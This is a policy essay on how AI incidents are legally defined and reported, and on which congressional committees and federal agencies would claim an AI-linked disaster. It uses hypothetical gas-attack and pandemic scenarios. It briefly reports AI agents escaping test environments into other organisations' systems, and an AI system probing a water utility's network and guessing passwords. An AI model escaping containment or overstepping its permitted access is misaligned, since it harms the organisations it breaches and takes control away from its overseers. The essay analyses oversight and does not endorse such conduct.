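The law does not define "materially contribute". Courts elsewhere have used similar words when claimants could not prove that the harm would otherwise have been avoided. In a British case from 1956, a foundry worker fell ill after breathing dust from two sources, and his employer was at fault for only one of them. The House of Lords held the employer liable because dust from that source had contributed materially to the illness, although nobody could show that the man would otherwise have stayed well. If Californian courts took the same approach, they could find that an AI contributed materially to an attack that might have happened without it.

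The exceptions make this less likely. The law excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form outside an AI model. This is a rough test of whether the model made a difference, and it can be hard to apply. If a model combined thirty public papers into one workable plan, for example, lawyers could dispute whether that plan was already public. The law also excludes risks from lawful activity by the federal government, so a lawful military strike would not count however much a model had contributed to it.

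Frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If lives are in imminent danger, they must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now has the same definitions, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes, but a stricter deadline. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it has. Reports go to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The act covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

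The original New York bill required that an AI had "caused or materially enabled" the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. But its definition of a "safety incident" also included events that gave evidence of an increased risk of such harm, according to the law firm Willkie (2025). The amended act has a lower casualty threshold but covers fewer near misses. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier models that includes incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

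### Definitions that bind nobody

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, has definitions that governments can borrow, and the Commission's draft reproduces them. An "AI incident" is an event in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, which can be as minor as one injury. A "serious AI incident" must involve a death or a similarly grave harm. If the AI could have caused harm but didn't, the event is an "AI hazard".

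The word "use" makes this definition much broader than the European one. It covers cases where a model helps a criminal by following instructions, even if the model worked exactly as its developer intended.

The AI Incident Database defines an incident even more broadly, as an "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is "implicated", according to *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025). Anyone can submit a news article, and editors decide whether to include it. Under this definition, they could list the Palm Springs bombing without knowing whether the chatbot had made any difference.

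| Definition | Causal test | Least harm that counts | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Incident or malfunction "directly or indirectly leads to" harm | One death or serious injury, or other serious harm | Provider, to national authorities | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure |
| EU, models with systemic risk | Same | Same | Provider, to the AI Office | "Without undue delay" |
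| California, SB 53 | Model "materially contributes" through listed conduct | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion; one injury if control or weights are lost | Frontier developer, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Same as California | Same as California | Frontier developer, to the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
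| OECD | Development, use or malfunction "directly or indirectly leads to" harm | One injury; possible harm is a "hazard" | Nobody has to | None |
| AI Incident Database | AI is "implicated" | Alleged harm or near harm | Anyone may submit an article | None |

### Sixty deaths and a downloaded model

In a hypothetical attack, a man releases poison gas in a concert hall and kills 60 people. He used an open-weight model, running on his own laptop, to help plan part of the attack. The model's developer is a foreign company that has never disclosed how much computing power it used to train it.

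In one version, the model only helped with logistics, by drawing up the attacker's timetable and writing the letters that got him a contractor's pass. In the other, it gave him expert help making the gas. For the table, we assume that the attack happened in each jurisdiction in turn.

| Definition | Model helped with logistics | Model gave expert help with the gas |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Counts, once a news article mentions the model | Counts |
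| OECD "serious AI incident" | Probably counts, if the pass got him into the hall | Counts |
| EU, high-risk systems | Doesn't count, because a general-purpose model on a laptop is not a high-risk system | Doesn't count, for the same reason |
| EU, models with systemic risk | Doubtful, because nothing clearly went wrong with the model | Arguably counts, if the model is powerful enough and was meant to refuse |
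| California, SB 53 | Doesn't count | Counts only for a frontier model, and only if the information was not already public |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Doesn't count | As in California, if the model was developed, deployed or operating partly in New York |
| New York, original bill | Doesn't count, with 60 victims | Doesn't count, with 60 victims |

The first version has the stranger result. A chemical weapon has killed more than 50 people, and an AI helped the killer reach them, but the attack is outside California's definition because the AI did not provide expert-level assistance with the weapon. A lawyer might argue that the pass helped him release the gas, but writing a letter is hardly expert-level assistance. The attacker was using the model throughout, so it did not act without human oversight either, and it did not escape anyone's control.

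### Why a report might never arrive

Even when the attack counts as an incident, probably no one would have to report it. The laws put the duty on the developer, which cannot see what people do with the copies of its model they download. California's 15-day reporting period begins when the developer discovers the incident, so here it might never begin.

The police have the laptop, but SB 53 does not require them to report what is on it. They could use the reporting channel that California must provide for the public, but the form has to explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, which a detective is unlikely to know. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports but only "may" review those from the public.

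The developer might also have no duty to report, because California only encourages reporting if the model used less computing power than the threshold. SB 53's whistleblower protection is slightly wider. It covers certain employees of frontier developers who warn about catastrophic risks from any of the company's general-purpose models, so it could protect an employee who raised a danger that the company did not have to report.

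Even if the developer read about the laptop in a newspaper, it could argue that its model had contributed nothing material or that the attacker had altered his copy. In Europe, the provider is the first to judge whether a causal link is likely. New York's rule is harder to avoid, because a company that knows enough to form a reasonable belief can't delay the deadline by declining to reach a conclusion. Yet the same act expressly lets large developers argue that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible for the harm.

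Developers have a financial incentive not to admit that their model contributed to an attack. The maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation, and it applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Admitting a material contribution to 60 deaths could cost far more if the families sued. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests, which may reassure the company's lawyers but also limits what the public learns. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish only an annual summary without names. Even if a developer met every deadline, the public might not learn that AI was involved in the gas attack.

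### When everyone knows who built the AI

Richards and colleagues found that having an identifiable responsible party, such as the company behind an AI, did not reliably bring more accountability. They used 962 incidents and 4,743 associated reports, which they downloaded from the AI Incident Database in March 2025.

They paid particular attention to 48 incidents for which the database's editors had tagged at least one report as a "response". The editors had meant the tag for official statements from companies that had built or used the AI, but only five of the 163 tagged reports were statements volunteered by a company. Many others described what victims, parents or legislators had done. Some contained comments that journalists or regulators had obtained from the responsible company, which often blamed someone else. For example, when a hospital algorithm for predicting sepsis made far more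 errors than advertised, a spokesperson for its developer pointed out that customers could adjust it.

The same organisation had built and deployed the AI in about 45 per cent of all incidents, but in only 33 per cent of those with a response. Nobody knew who had built or deployed the AI in 9.4 per cent of all incidents and 29 per cent of those with a response. Most of these incidents involved deepfakes. After a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, learned in 2023 that fake nude images of its pupils were circulating, parents organised, the police investigated and members of Congress reintroduced a bill. Richards and colleagues suggest that victims turned to legislators partly because they had no company to hold responsible.

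The numbers are weaker evidence than the examples. A third of 48 incidents is 16, and 45 per cent would have been about 22, so chance could explain the difference. The tags also cover both companies' responses and other people's anger, so a high count may mean that nobody has answered for the harm. Richards and colleagues warn that the database depends on English-language news and a few prolific submitters. Their evidence is enough to reject the idea that naming a company is sufficient, but not to show that anonymity helps.

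Whether the law already covered the harm seems to have mattered more. Large companies engaged more seriously when a regulator could put pressure on them or the victim was another organisation. Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay posted racist messages, but it opened an inquiry within a month in another case, where the victim was an organisation. A legal definition can therefore affect accountability even when everybody knows who built the AI.

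### Broad or narrow?

The case for a narrow definition is mostly practical. If every harm with some connection to AI were reportable, officials would spend their time on trivial reports and might miss the serious ones. The Commission gives this reason in its draft for interpreting part of its definition strictly. A threshold of 50 victims is also easy to check and spares small companies much of the paperwork.

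But with a threshold that high, officials learn mainly from disasters. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that SB 53 was supposed to give the government evidence about AI risks before it wrote stricter rules (Ziosi, 2026). The law then missed the most informative incident of its first year. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 as a state senator, has said California should have kept his earlier, broader bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

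OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, asked California in August to extend it to models still in training or evaluation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, quotes the company's proposed wording, which covers conduct that could "bypass a third party’s security controls" and expose confidential information. The change is sensible, but it closely fits the last incident and would not cover the concert hall case.

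Broad definitions can mislead if people treat them as verdicts. Under the OECD's wording, the NSA's November outage might count as an AI incident because people had used AI to find the flaws that led to the patches. Calling it one would make a poor headline, but including it in the records would help researchers count how often hurried patches cause failures.

How broadly the law defines an AI incident should depend on the legal consequences of meeting the definition. A report takes little effort and can rest on suspicion, but a fine or a ban should require much better evidence that the AI contributed to the harm. Drug regulators already accept reports of suspected side effects from doctors, patients and manufacturers without requiring proof that the drug was responsible, and look for patterns afterwards.

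A similar rule for police and coroners would reach open-weight models, because the investigators who have the suspect's laptop would do the reporting. If the rule covered every suspect who had ever used a chatbot, it would produce many useless reports, since more than a billion people use AI. Detectives would have to record which part of the plan the AI had helped with and whether the attacker had used its advice.

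## Committees and agencies that would claim an AI disaster

If someone did report the AI model on the concert-hall attacker's laptop, the report would go to a state office or to Brussels. No federal law settles which committee or agency in Washington should deal with it. Many congressional committees would want to, since almost all of them were holding hearings and introducing bills on AI by October 2025, according to the *Federal AI Landscape Report* (2025), a guide by the lobbying firm BGR Group. The committee that prevailed would call the witnesses it knew and propose remedies it had the power to write, so committees competing to handle a disaster are also competing, in part, to define what kind of disaster it was.

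Federal agencies might be less eager than senators to claim an AI disaster. A senator can hold a hearing on an attack without having to prevent the next one, but an agency that takes responsibility for a danger is held accountable for it afterwards.

### How a committee comes to own a subject

House and Senate rules list the subjects each committee covers, usually ten to fifteen. The political scientist David King (1994), in *The Nature of Congressional Committee Jurisdictions*, called these subjects a committee's *statutory jurisdiction*. Most scholars had studied only these lists, which rarely change, and had concluded that committees' jurisdictions rarely change either.

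King found that committee jurisdiction changes all the time, through bills that the rules do not clearly assign to any committee. The parliamentarians, unelected clerks who advise each chamber on procedure, have to send every new bill to a committee within 24 hours. Their choice becomes a precedent for later bills on the same subject. King called jurisdiction gained this way *common law jurisdiction* and found it just as binding as the written rules. "If you lose with the parliamentarians, you've lost forever", a former staff director told him. The official book of precedents recorded an average of 18 such gains a year between 1935 and 1963, and that count is incomplete. Some committees employ "border cops", staff who guard the committee's subjects and look for new ones.

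The parliamentarians decide unclear cases by "the weight of the bill", looking for the committee with the expertise closest to most of the text. The Senate's rules similarly give a disputed bill to the committee whose subject "predominates" in it. After a hybrid catastrophe, a clerk would therefore have a day to do something close to cause selection, based on the wording of a bill.

This gives the people who draft the bill a good deal of influence. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described three safety bills, each giving work to a different department. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would make the Commerce Department responsible for AI safety. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department test advanced models, and Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would let the Department of Homeland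 Security order a model's shutdown. Naming a department strengthens the case for sending a bill to the committee that oversees that department, though it does not decide the matter. Senator Mark Warner's bill on AI and jobs, which would set up a voluntary scheme for companies to share workforce data with the Labor Department, went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions, according to a tracker from the American Action Forum, a think tank.

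Legislators may even change what they propose to keep control of it. De Figueiredo (2013), in *Committee Jurisdiction, Congressional Behavior and Policy Outcomes*, developed a model of such contests and tested it on internet copyright bills from 1999 and 2000. In the model, a member may initially propose a policy other than the one they most want because it gives their committee a better claim to jurisdiction. After an AI disaster, a senator who wanted to make companies pay for harm might propose something their committee could handle instead, such as an emergency-response plan. De Figueiredo also concluded that these contests generally make the final policy more moderate.

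Committees seldom take established subjects from one another. According to King, almost all changes in jurisdiction concern new subjects, or old ones that an event has led people to see differently. AI is a new subject and a catastrophe would be such an event, so the first bills afterwards could settle for years which committee handles AI. If the first important law after a gas attack were a chemical weapons law with a clause on chatbots, the committee that handled it would have a precedent for chemical attacks planned with AI, but no committee would gain a claim to AI in general.

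Congress can also send a bill to several committees, and since 1995 the House has had to name one of them as primary. When King wrote, 15 to 20 per cent of House bills went to more than one committee, and each committee was expected to work only on the parts within its jurisdiction. A large bill on a hybrid catastrophe could therefore have a separate section for each cause, written by people who had little contact with one another.

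In an emergency, party leaders may ignore committee jurisdiction. In October 2001 the House Judiciary Committee unanimously approved its own version of the PATRIOT Act, but House leaders replaced it with a text closer to the Senate's. Leaders also decide whether a bill gets a vote. In September 2026, Senator John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, told Roll Call he didn't see an AI proposal ready for a vote. Committee jurisdiction probably matters most in the months after emergency legislation passes, when fewer people are watching.

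### What a hearing can do without a bill

A committee can hold a hearing without a bill, and the limits on the hearing's subject are loose. King quotes James Florio, who chaired a House subcommittee in the 1980s and used its authority over the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition agency, to move into trade. "From the forum you affect public opinion and from that you get clout", Florio said. In *Nonlegislative Hearings and Policy Change in Congress* (1995), Jeffery Talbert, Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner argued that committees use hearings without a bill to claim subjects and to pressure the committees that already control them.

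The choice of committee matters because committees are biased in what they hear. In *The Destruction of Issue Monopolies in Congress*, Jones, Baumgartner and Talbert (1993) followed several issues through the hearing process and found significant bias in particular committees. For example, Baumgartner and Jones found that hearings on pesticides concentrated on their benefits to crops while agriculture committees had the subject largely to themselves. Committees interested in health and the environment later asked about the effects on people and wildlife.

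Biotechnology may be a closer parallel to AI, because it concerned medicines, crops, patents and the environment. Adam Sheingate's *Structure and Opportunity* (2006) uses it to study how unclear boundaries between committees give enterprising members a chance to raise an issue. No committee had to take biotechnology from another that already controlled it.

Congressional committees approached AI in the same way in 2025 and 2026. The House Energy and Commerce Committee, which King considered the most expansive in the House, held a hearing on AI and biology in December 2025. The committee's *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology* (2025) gives three exchanges from the hearing. One witness, Dr Pannu, suggested that Congress require DNA manufacturers to screen their orders for dangerous sequences. Another, Mr McKnight, described taking samples at airports and using AI to look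 for new or engineered pathogens. These are sensible precautions, but they apply to DNA suppliers and disease surveillance, not to a company whose chatbot helped design a pathogen. Members may also have discussed chatbots in parts of the hearing that the committee did not excerpt.

The following June, a subcommittee of the House Homeland Security Committee held a hearing on how AI could strengthen American defences against hacking and how hackers could use it (House Homeland Security Committee, *Subcommittee Chairman Ogles Opens Hearing on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The witnesses included a Google vice-president, the founder of a security company and the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body (Hendrix, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*, 2026). Two years earlier, the full committee, which deals with border and airport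 security, had made the very broad claim that it had an "oversight obligation" to make sure that the country used AI properly.

The House Judiciary Committee has a subcommittee with AI in its name, alongside courts, intellectual property and the internet. *The Staffer's Guide to Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, mentions the committee's hearings on the intellectual property problems that AI raises. With that history, the subcommittee would probably be better prepared for a copyright dispute than for the poisoning of a city.

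### Senator Hawley and the disaster subcommittee

The Senate's inquiry into the Hugging Face intrusion began in an unlikely panel, the Subcommittee on Disaster Management, District of Columbia, and Census, chaired by Hawley, a Missouri Republican. In early September 2026 he wrote to Sam Altman of OpenAI, demanding internal communications and technical records by 1 October. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reported that the letter also cited Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic with a public warning about human extinction. Hawley accused OpenAI of giving outside investigators too little information and asked, "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?"

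The word "rogue" in that question implies that the AI is the source of the trouble, and "liable" implies that a company would pay for it. At the hearing on 30 September, which Altman declined to attend, Hawley described the principle as "if you break it, you pay for it", according to Liu. Paul Ohm of Georgetown suggested strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness or intent, for cases where AI agents kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure.

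Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, gave senators a different account at the same hearing. He described an attempted break-in at a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI system had pointed the attacker to the network that controls the equipment and quickly tried thousands of passwords, but the attempt failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Gaudette said that many small and medium-sized American utilities lacked the money and staff to monitor their networks. Although a hearing titled "Rogue AI" was unlikely to produce many headlines about passwords, his evidence supported help for water companies at least as much as new rules for AI companies.

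Some of the senators were more worried about falling behind China. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, expected China to carry on if the United States paused. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that a government that restricts the internet as tightly as China's does would let AI agents operate unchecked.

The hearing gave Hawley publicity and a record to cite, but not control over legislation. His bill with Blumenthal would assign the testing to the Energy Department, which his subcommittee does not oversee. His chairmanship will also end in January 2027, because the Democrats won both chambers in November. The hearing could still help the Senate's homeland security committee in a later dispute over jurisdiction, since its members can now say they investigated an AI incident before any other Senate committee held a comparable hearing. This is an inference from King's research, and no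 parliamentarian has ruled on it.

### What happened when "homeland security" needed a committee

After 11 September 2001, the whole government agreed that homeland security was a priority. In 2002 Congress combined all or part of 22 agencies into one department but left its own committees largely unchanged. Two years later, the 9/11 Commission found that the new department's leaders appeared before 88 committees and subcommittees. It recommended a single main point of oversight in each chamber.

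The House made its temporary homeland security committee permanent in 2005, but older committees kept many of their responsibilities. The Senate added "Homeland Security" to the name of its governmental affairs committee without giving it jurisdiction over all of the Department of Homeland Security's work. In 2014 the former 9/11 commissioners reported that the number of committees and subcommittees overseeing the department had increased to 92.

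The Congressional Research Service's *Resolving House Committee Jurisdictional Disputes* quotes a House chairman: "Nobody in this institution gives up jurisdiction they believe is rightfully theirs." The transport committee could agree that terrorism was the country's most important problem and still regard ports as part of its jurisdiction.

Peter May, Ashley Jochim and Joshua Sapotichne argued in *Constructing Homeland Security: An Anemic Policy Regime* (2011) that the idea of homeland security and the institutions behind it were too weak to hold together fields as different as border protection, food safety and public health. Each field had its own interest groups and routines before 2001 and largely kept them.

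AI policy would face a similar difficulty with less help, because AI has no department of its own. After an AI-assisted pandemic, everyone might agree that AI had become a threat to national security while the health committees continued to fund vaccines and the agriculture committees to protect farms. Treating AI as a security threat would add a committee or two to those already involved, without replacing any of them.

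Several committees looking at one disaster may find facts that a single committee would have missed, but having several does not guarantee that they will. For example, none of the many bioterrorism hearings held around the time of the anthrax letters mentioned Army laboratories in its title.

### A committee for AI

Gallego proposed a more direct solution in September 2026, when he wrote to the leaders of both parties in the Senate asking for a *select committee*, which a chamber creates for a particular subject. He asked for shared leadership between the parties and the power to compel testimony (Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*). He wanted the committee to examine national security, jobs, children, elections, energy and much else. On 29 September, the day before Hawley's hearing, Gallego introduced a resolution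 to create it, according to Targeted News Service. Senator Ben Ray Luján also called for such a committee that day, according to Keith's *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (2026).

The idea of a new committee on AI became part of a Senate leadership contest after the midterms. Senator John Hickenlooper wrote to the two candidates for majority leader, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, that the Senate was acting "too slowly" on AI, and suggested a select committee that would "complement" the existing ones (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). Van Hollen replied with a plan for a joint committee, with members from both chambers, and promised to strengthen existing committees as well (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). The Center for American Progress supports a joint committee specifically to address the danger of AI systems that automate AI research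 (*A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*).

"Complement" is a diplomatic word, because senators with seats on powerful committees would have to vote for the new one and would be more willing to do so if it took nothing from them. Obernolte ran into this problem in early 2025 when he proposed a select committee for the House. FedScoop's *California Republican looks to codify NAIRR, establish select committee on AI* reports that he said existing policy committees were pushing back, and that he was ready to accept a working group or task force if it provided "some kind of nucleus".

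The dispute continued over Obernolte's later bill with Trahan. The House majority leader, Steve Scalise, said he would look to Energy and Commerce for AI legislation rather than to Obernolte, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). House Democrats' own AI commission rejected the bill on the day the draft came out. They had handled jurisdiction by making the senior Democrats on the science committee and on Energy and Commerce automatic co-chairs, as Route Fifty's *New House commission to scrutinize AI's impact on the economy* (2025) reported. This made the commission unlikely to offend either committee, but it had no power to pass legislation.

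The most important detail in any of these plans is whether the new committee could write laws. Gallego's letter asked for legislative recommendations. By November he was saying that a select committee could write laws within six months, according to The Phoenix Focal's *Gallego Calls for Ban on Self-Learning AI, Pre-Release Safety Tests* (2026). Those are very different powers, and earlier committees show what each can achieve:

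- In 2007 the House created a select committee on climate change without the power to write laws, after objections from John Dingell, who chaired Energy and Commerce. The main climate bill of 2009 came from Energy and Commerce, and the select committee closed in 2011.
- The House's select committee on China, created in 2023, also lacked that power. Its leaders introduced a bill to force the sale of TikTok, Energy and Commerce approved it by 50 votes to 0 two days later, and it became law within two months.
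- The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy could write laws from 1946 until Congress abolished it in 1977. For much of that time it was also one of nuclear power's strongest supporters.

The TikTok bill suggests that a select committee can succeed without legislative power if an established committee wants the same thing. The atomic energy committee is a warning about what can happen when one committee controls an issue. A single committee on AI would be an obvious target for companies' lobbyists, and it might attract members who were enthusiastic about the technology or whose states had many data centres. People who thought it too friendly to the industry would have fewer other places to turn.

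In 2023, Schumer organised off-the-record meetings on AI for senators instead of leaving the subject to committee hearings. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, called this a consequential mistake and urged the next leader not to repeat it. Their objection would be stronger after a disaster. Private meetings might help senators learn quickly, but families, reporters and rival investigators would have no record of what the companies had told Congress.

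### The agencies already involved

Agencies need legal power to act, so they cannot simply hold an exploratory hearing. Most of the relevant powers are older than today's AI.

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls, which exist to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign buyers, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. A Lawfare article from October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, described the result as licensing in practice, although an executive order that same month had disclaimed any licensing requirement. Commerce had extended its authority much as King's committees do, by applying a power it already held to a new subject. It could therefore take a model off the market after a disaster more quickly than any other agency.

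Another reason Trahan gave for preferring Commerce is that it would keep AI safety "out in the open where the public can see it" instead of inside the national security agencies. But Commerce also exists to promote American business, and an agency with both jobs may hesitate to blame an American product.

If a disaster looked like a crime, the FBI would arrive before the Commerce Department. A 2016 presidential directive on major cyber incidents assigned the FBI to pursue the attacker, the Department of Homeland Security to help the victim, and the intelligence director's office to bring the intelligence together. It assigned no agency to find out why an AI model behaved as it did. The FBI would treat a chatbot log as evidence against a suspect, as the prosecutors in Palm Springs did.

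The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, advises companies and local governments on computer security. Gaudette asked senators to give utilities a clearer federal point of contact during attacks, and CISA would be a natural choice. But it mostly cannot give orders to private companies, and it lost about a third of its staff in 2025. At the June hearing, Jack Cable, who runs the security company Corridor, said that organisations had fixed only 6 per cent of 1,500 flaws that Anthropic's AI model had helped to find, according to Legis1. If hackers used one of the unfixed flaws to cut off a city's water, CISA would have to explain why its warnings had not been enough.

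The health department would lead the medical response to a pathogen, regardless of who released it or how they made it. Its doctors would have little reason to study the attacker's chatbot during the emergency, and afterwards they would probably ask for money for vaccines, hospitals and laboratories. The Pentagon would play a larger role if a foreign government were suspected. It also buys a lot of AI, so it would have reasons to avoid a broad inquiry into whether such systems are reliable, as it did after the Minab strike.

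The newest claimant is the intelligence director, Jay Clayton, whom President Trump named to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" announced on 4 October, according to the Washington Examiner. Clayton did not blame the November outages on a cyberattack, so the evidence so far is against expecting intelligence agencies to blame an AI disaster on the foreign enemies they specialise in. But intelligence officials can keep their evidence secret, which would make a mistaken explanation harder to correct.

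### Why an agency might decline

In *Bureaucracy* (1989), the political scientist James Q. Wilson argued that agency executives often care more about autonomy than power. By autonomy he meant a clear task and few rivals or critics. He thought executives tended to avoid tasks that were far from their agency's main mission, would divide the people it serves, or had embarrassed it before. J. Edgar Hoover, who ran the FBI for decades, kept it away from drug cases partly because he feared they would corrupt his agents. The bureau did not get a formal share of drug enforcement until 1982, ten years after his death.

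Later researchers have put more emphasis on reputation. Daniel Carpenter's *Reputation and Power* (2010) traced much of the FDA's authority over medicines to its reputation for protecting patients. Moshe Maor's *Organizational Reputation and Jurisdictional Claims* (2010) used the same idea to study when the FDA claimed or disclaimed authority over products. On this view, an agency considers whether taking on a new subject would make it look more or less competent at the work people value it for.

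An agency can refuse jurisdiction for decades. The FDA long said that it had no authority over ordinary cigarettes unless the maker advertised health benefits. It reversed its position in 1996, the Supreme Court ruled against it in 2000, and Congress gave it the authority in 2009. Unclear law and powerful tobacco-state politicians contributed to the delay, but so did the FDA's concern for its reputation, since its job was to certify products as safe and cigarettes were a poor fit for that role.

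AI has several of the features that Wilson thought would discourage an agency from taking on a task. The public notices failures but not the attacks that a safety test prevented. Companies would complain that the agency was slowing them down, and safety groups that it was letting dangerous models through. An official who approves a model may also have to defend that decision after somebody uses the model in a way that no test covered.

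If Commerce had tested a model before its release and raised no objection, a disaster involving that model would also be a failure by Commerce. Its officials would then have a reason to prefer a story about a determined terrorist or a careless utility, and to play down the model's role, even though Commerce could be the agency that knew most about it. This has not happened, but it follows from the research on blame avoidance, and it is a reason to have someone else investigate.

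A disaster could also make agencies more willing to take on AI. When the public is demanding action, refusing a job can damage an agency's reputation more than failing at it, and large budgets tend to come with the job. The agencies most likely to come forward are those that can describe AI as part of something they already do well. The FBI could describe it as a weapon, and the health department could describe it as a new source of outbreaks. Either agency would take on the disaster but treat AI as a detail of it.

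### One regulator in Brussels

The European Commission has less choice about whether to get involved. The Next Web reported that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems.

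Hawley's subcommittee could ask about the same kind of event, but it could not fine anyone, as the Commission can. The law gives the Commission authority over the models themselves, so it did not first have to describe the intrusions as a disaster, a cyberattack or a consumer fraud. This makes it easier for European officials to examine the AI part of a hybrid catastrophe, even if another cause dominates the news.

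The arrangement has gaps, however. National police and prosecutors would pursue an attacker, and national authorities supervise most high-risk AI systems. The AI Act does not cover systems used only for defence or national security, so it would not cover a European equivalent of the Minab strike. If the Act's research exemption covers the tests at OpenAI and Anthropic, the Commission will have a clear right to regulate AI models but not the events that prompted its first investigations.

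### Five stories and where each would lead

The table applies these findings to the United States, and every row is a prediction. Entries marked "Inference" rest mainly on the theories above, while the others are based on an existing responsibility or a comparable case.

| Story that prevails | Likely lead committee | Likely lead agency | Likely first remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pathogen caused it | House Energy and Commerce; Senate health committee, as in 2002 | Health department, with the FBI if the release was deliberate | Money for vaccines and hospitals, as in 2002; compulsory DNA screening (inference) |
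| A perpetrator caused it | House and Senate Judiciary, which oversee the FBI | FBI | Prosecution; then a duty on AI companies to report dangerous users (inference) |
| A hostile state caused it | Intelligence committees, as after the SolarWinds hack of 2020; Armed Services if the country retaliates (inference) | FBI and intelligence agencies to identify the state; Pentagon for a military response | Sanctions, as after SolarWinds; tighter export controls on AI (inference) |
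| A negligent company caused it | Judiciary for liability, Commerce committees for consumer protection (inference) | State attorneys general, as in 2026; FTC (inference) | Lawsuits for damages and court orders |
| A runaway AI caused it | Disputed: Senate Commerce, Senate Homeland Security or a new select committee (inference) | Commerce, which has already forced a company to withdraw models (inference) | Temporary withdrawal of the model, then compulsory testing (inference) |

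Only the last two stories lead directly to remedies that would change how companies build or sell AI. The others could lead there eventually, for example if prosecutors published chat logs, but their committees and agencies would deal with other matters first. The runaway-AI story also has the least certain route through Congress, because its supporters would have to argue over which committee had jurisdiction while the health committees were already passing a budget.

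The table also assumes that one story prevails, and no federal body has the job of comparing all five. After a plane crash, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates every plausible cause, and it neither regulates airlines nor decides who pays. In 2022 the government created a rough equivalent for computer security, the Cyber Safety Review Board. The Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025, while they were investigating a Chinese intrusion into American telephone networks. After the Hugging Face intrusion, the closest thing to such an inquiry came from two nonprofits that OpenAI had chosen to let in.

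## A deliberate pandemic in which the attacker had used AI: a worked scenario

With no federal body comparing the possible causes of a deliberate pandemic, the public would learn of each cause when somebody had evidence of it and a reason to publicise it. The evidence about AI would probably come last.

### March: an illness, then a virus

In an invented outbreak, hospitals in one American city admit 40 people with severe pneumonia in the first week of March. Doctors can't find the cause. The city's health commissioner talks about a bad flu season. A local television station discovers that several patients work in the same office building and asks about its ventilation. In Stone's terms, these are stories of accident and neglect, and few people have a reason to dispute them yet.

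The first thing most people hear about AI and this disease may well be that AI is helping. Even that week, a company that sells disease-tracking software might announce that its AI had detected the cluster before the health department did. As the outbreak grows, other companies will use AI to look for drugs and vaccines.

By the end of the month there are 3,000 cases in four countries, and laboratories have identified a previously unknown virus. Some virologists think it came from animals, as most new human viruses do, and they want more monitoring of farms and wildlife. Others suspect a laboratory accident, as do politicians who have distrusted such laboratories for years. Both camps already have arguments from the debate over the origin of COVID-19, which is still unresolved. A foreign government whose citizens are dying asks why the Americans took three weeks to share samples.

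Somebody will also suggest that an AI made the virus. That would probably become the main headline only if a respected scientist said publicly that the virus looked artificial, and even then the obvious suspects would be human engineers. A virus designed with AI's help may show no sign of it, so a person who correctly guesses in March that AI was involved has no better evidence than the people who guess wrong.

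### April: someone claims responsibility

In April a newspaper receives a message from a person who claims to have released the virus. The message includes a fact that health officials had not made public. The FBI opens a criminal investigation, and officials start to use the word "bioterrorism", which they can use before they know whether the attacker is a foreign agent or a private citizen. Within days, the people who had blamed farms or laboratories lose most of their audience.

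AI would lead the news at this point if the message's author boasted of using it. The boast might be a lie, perhaps meant to frighten people or protect an accomplice, but reporters could quote it and would have no way to check it. An AI company might also come forward with information from its own records, though its lawyers would want to be very sure of it first.

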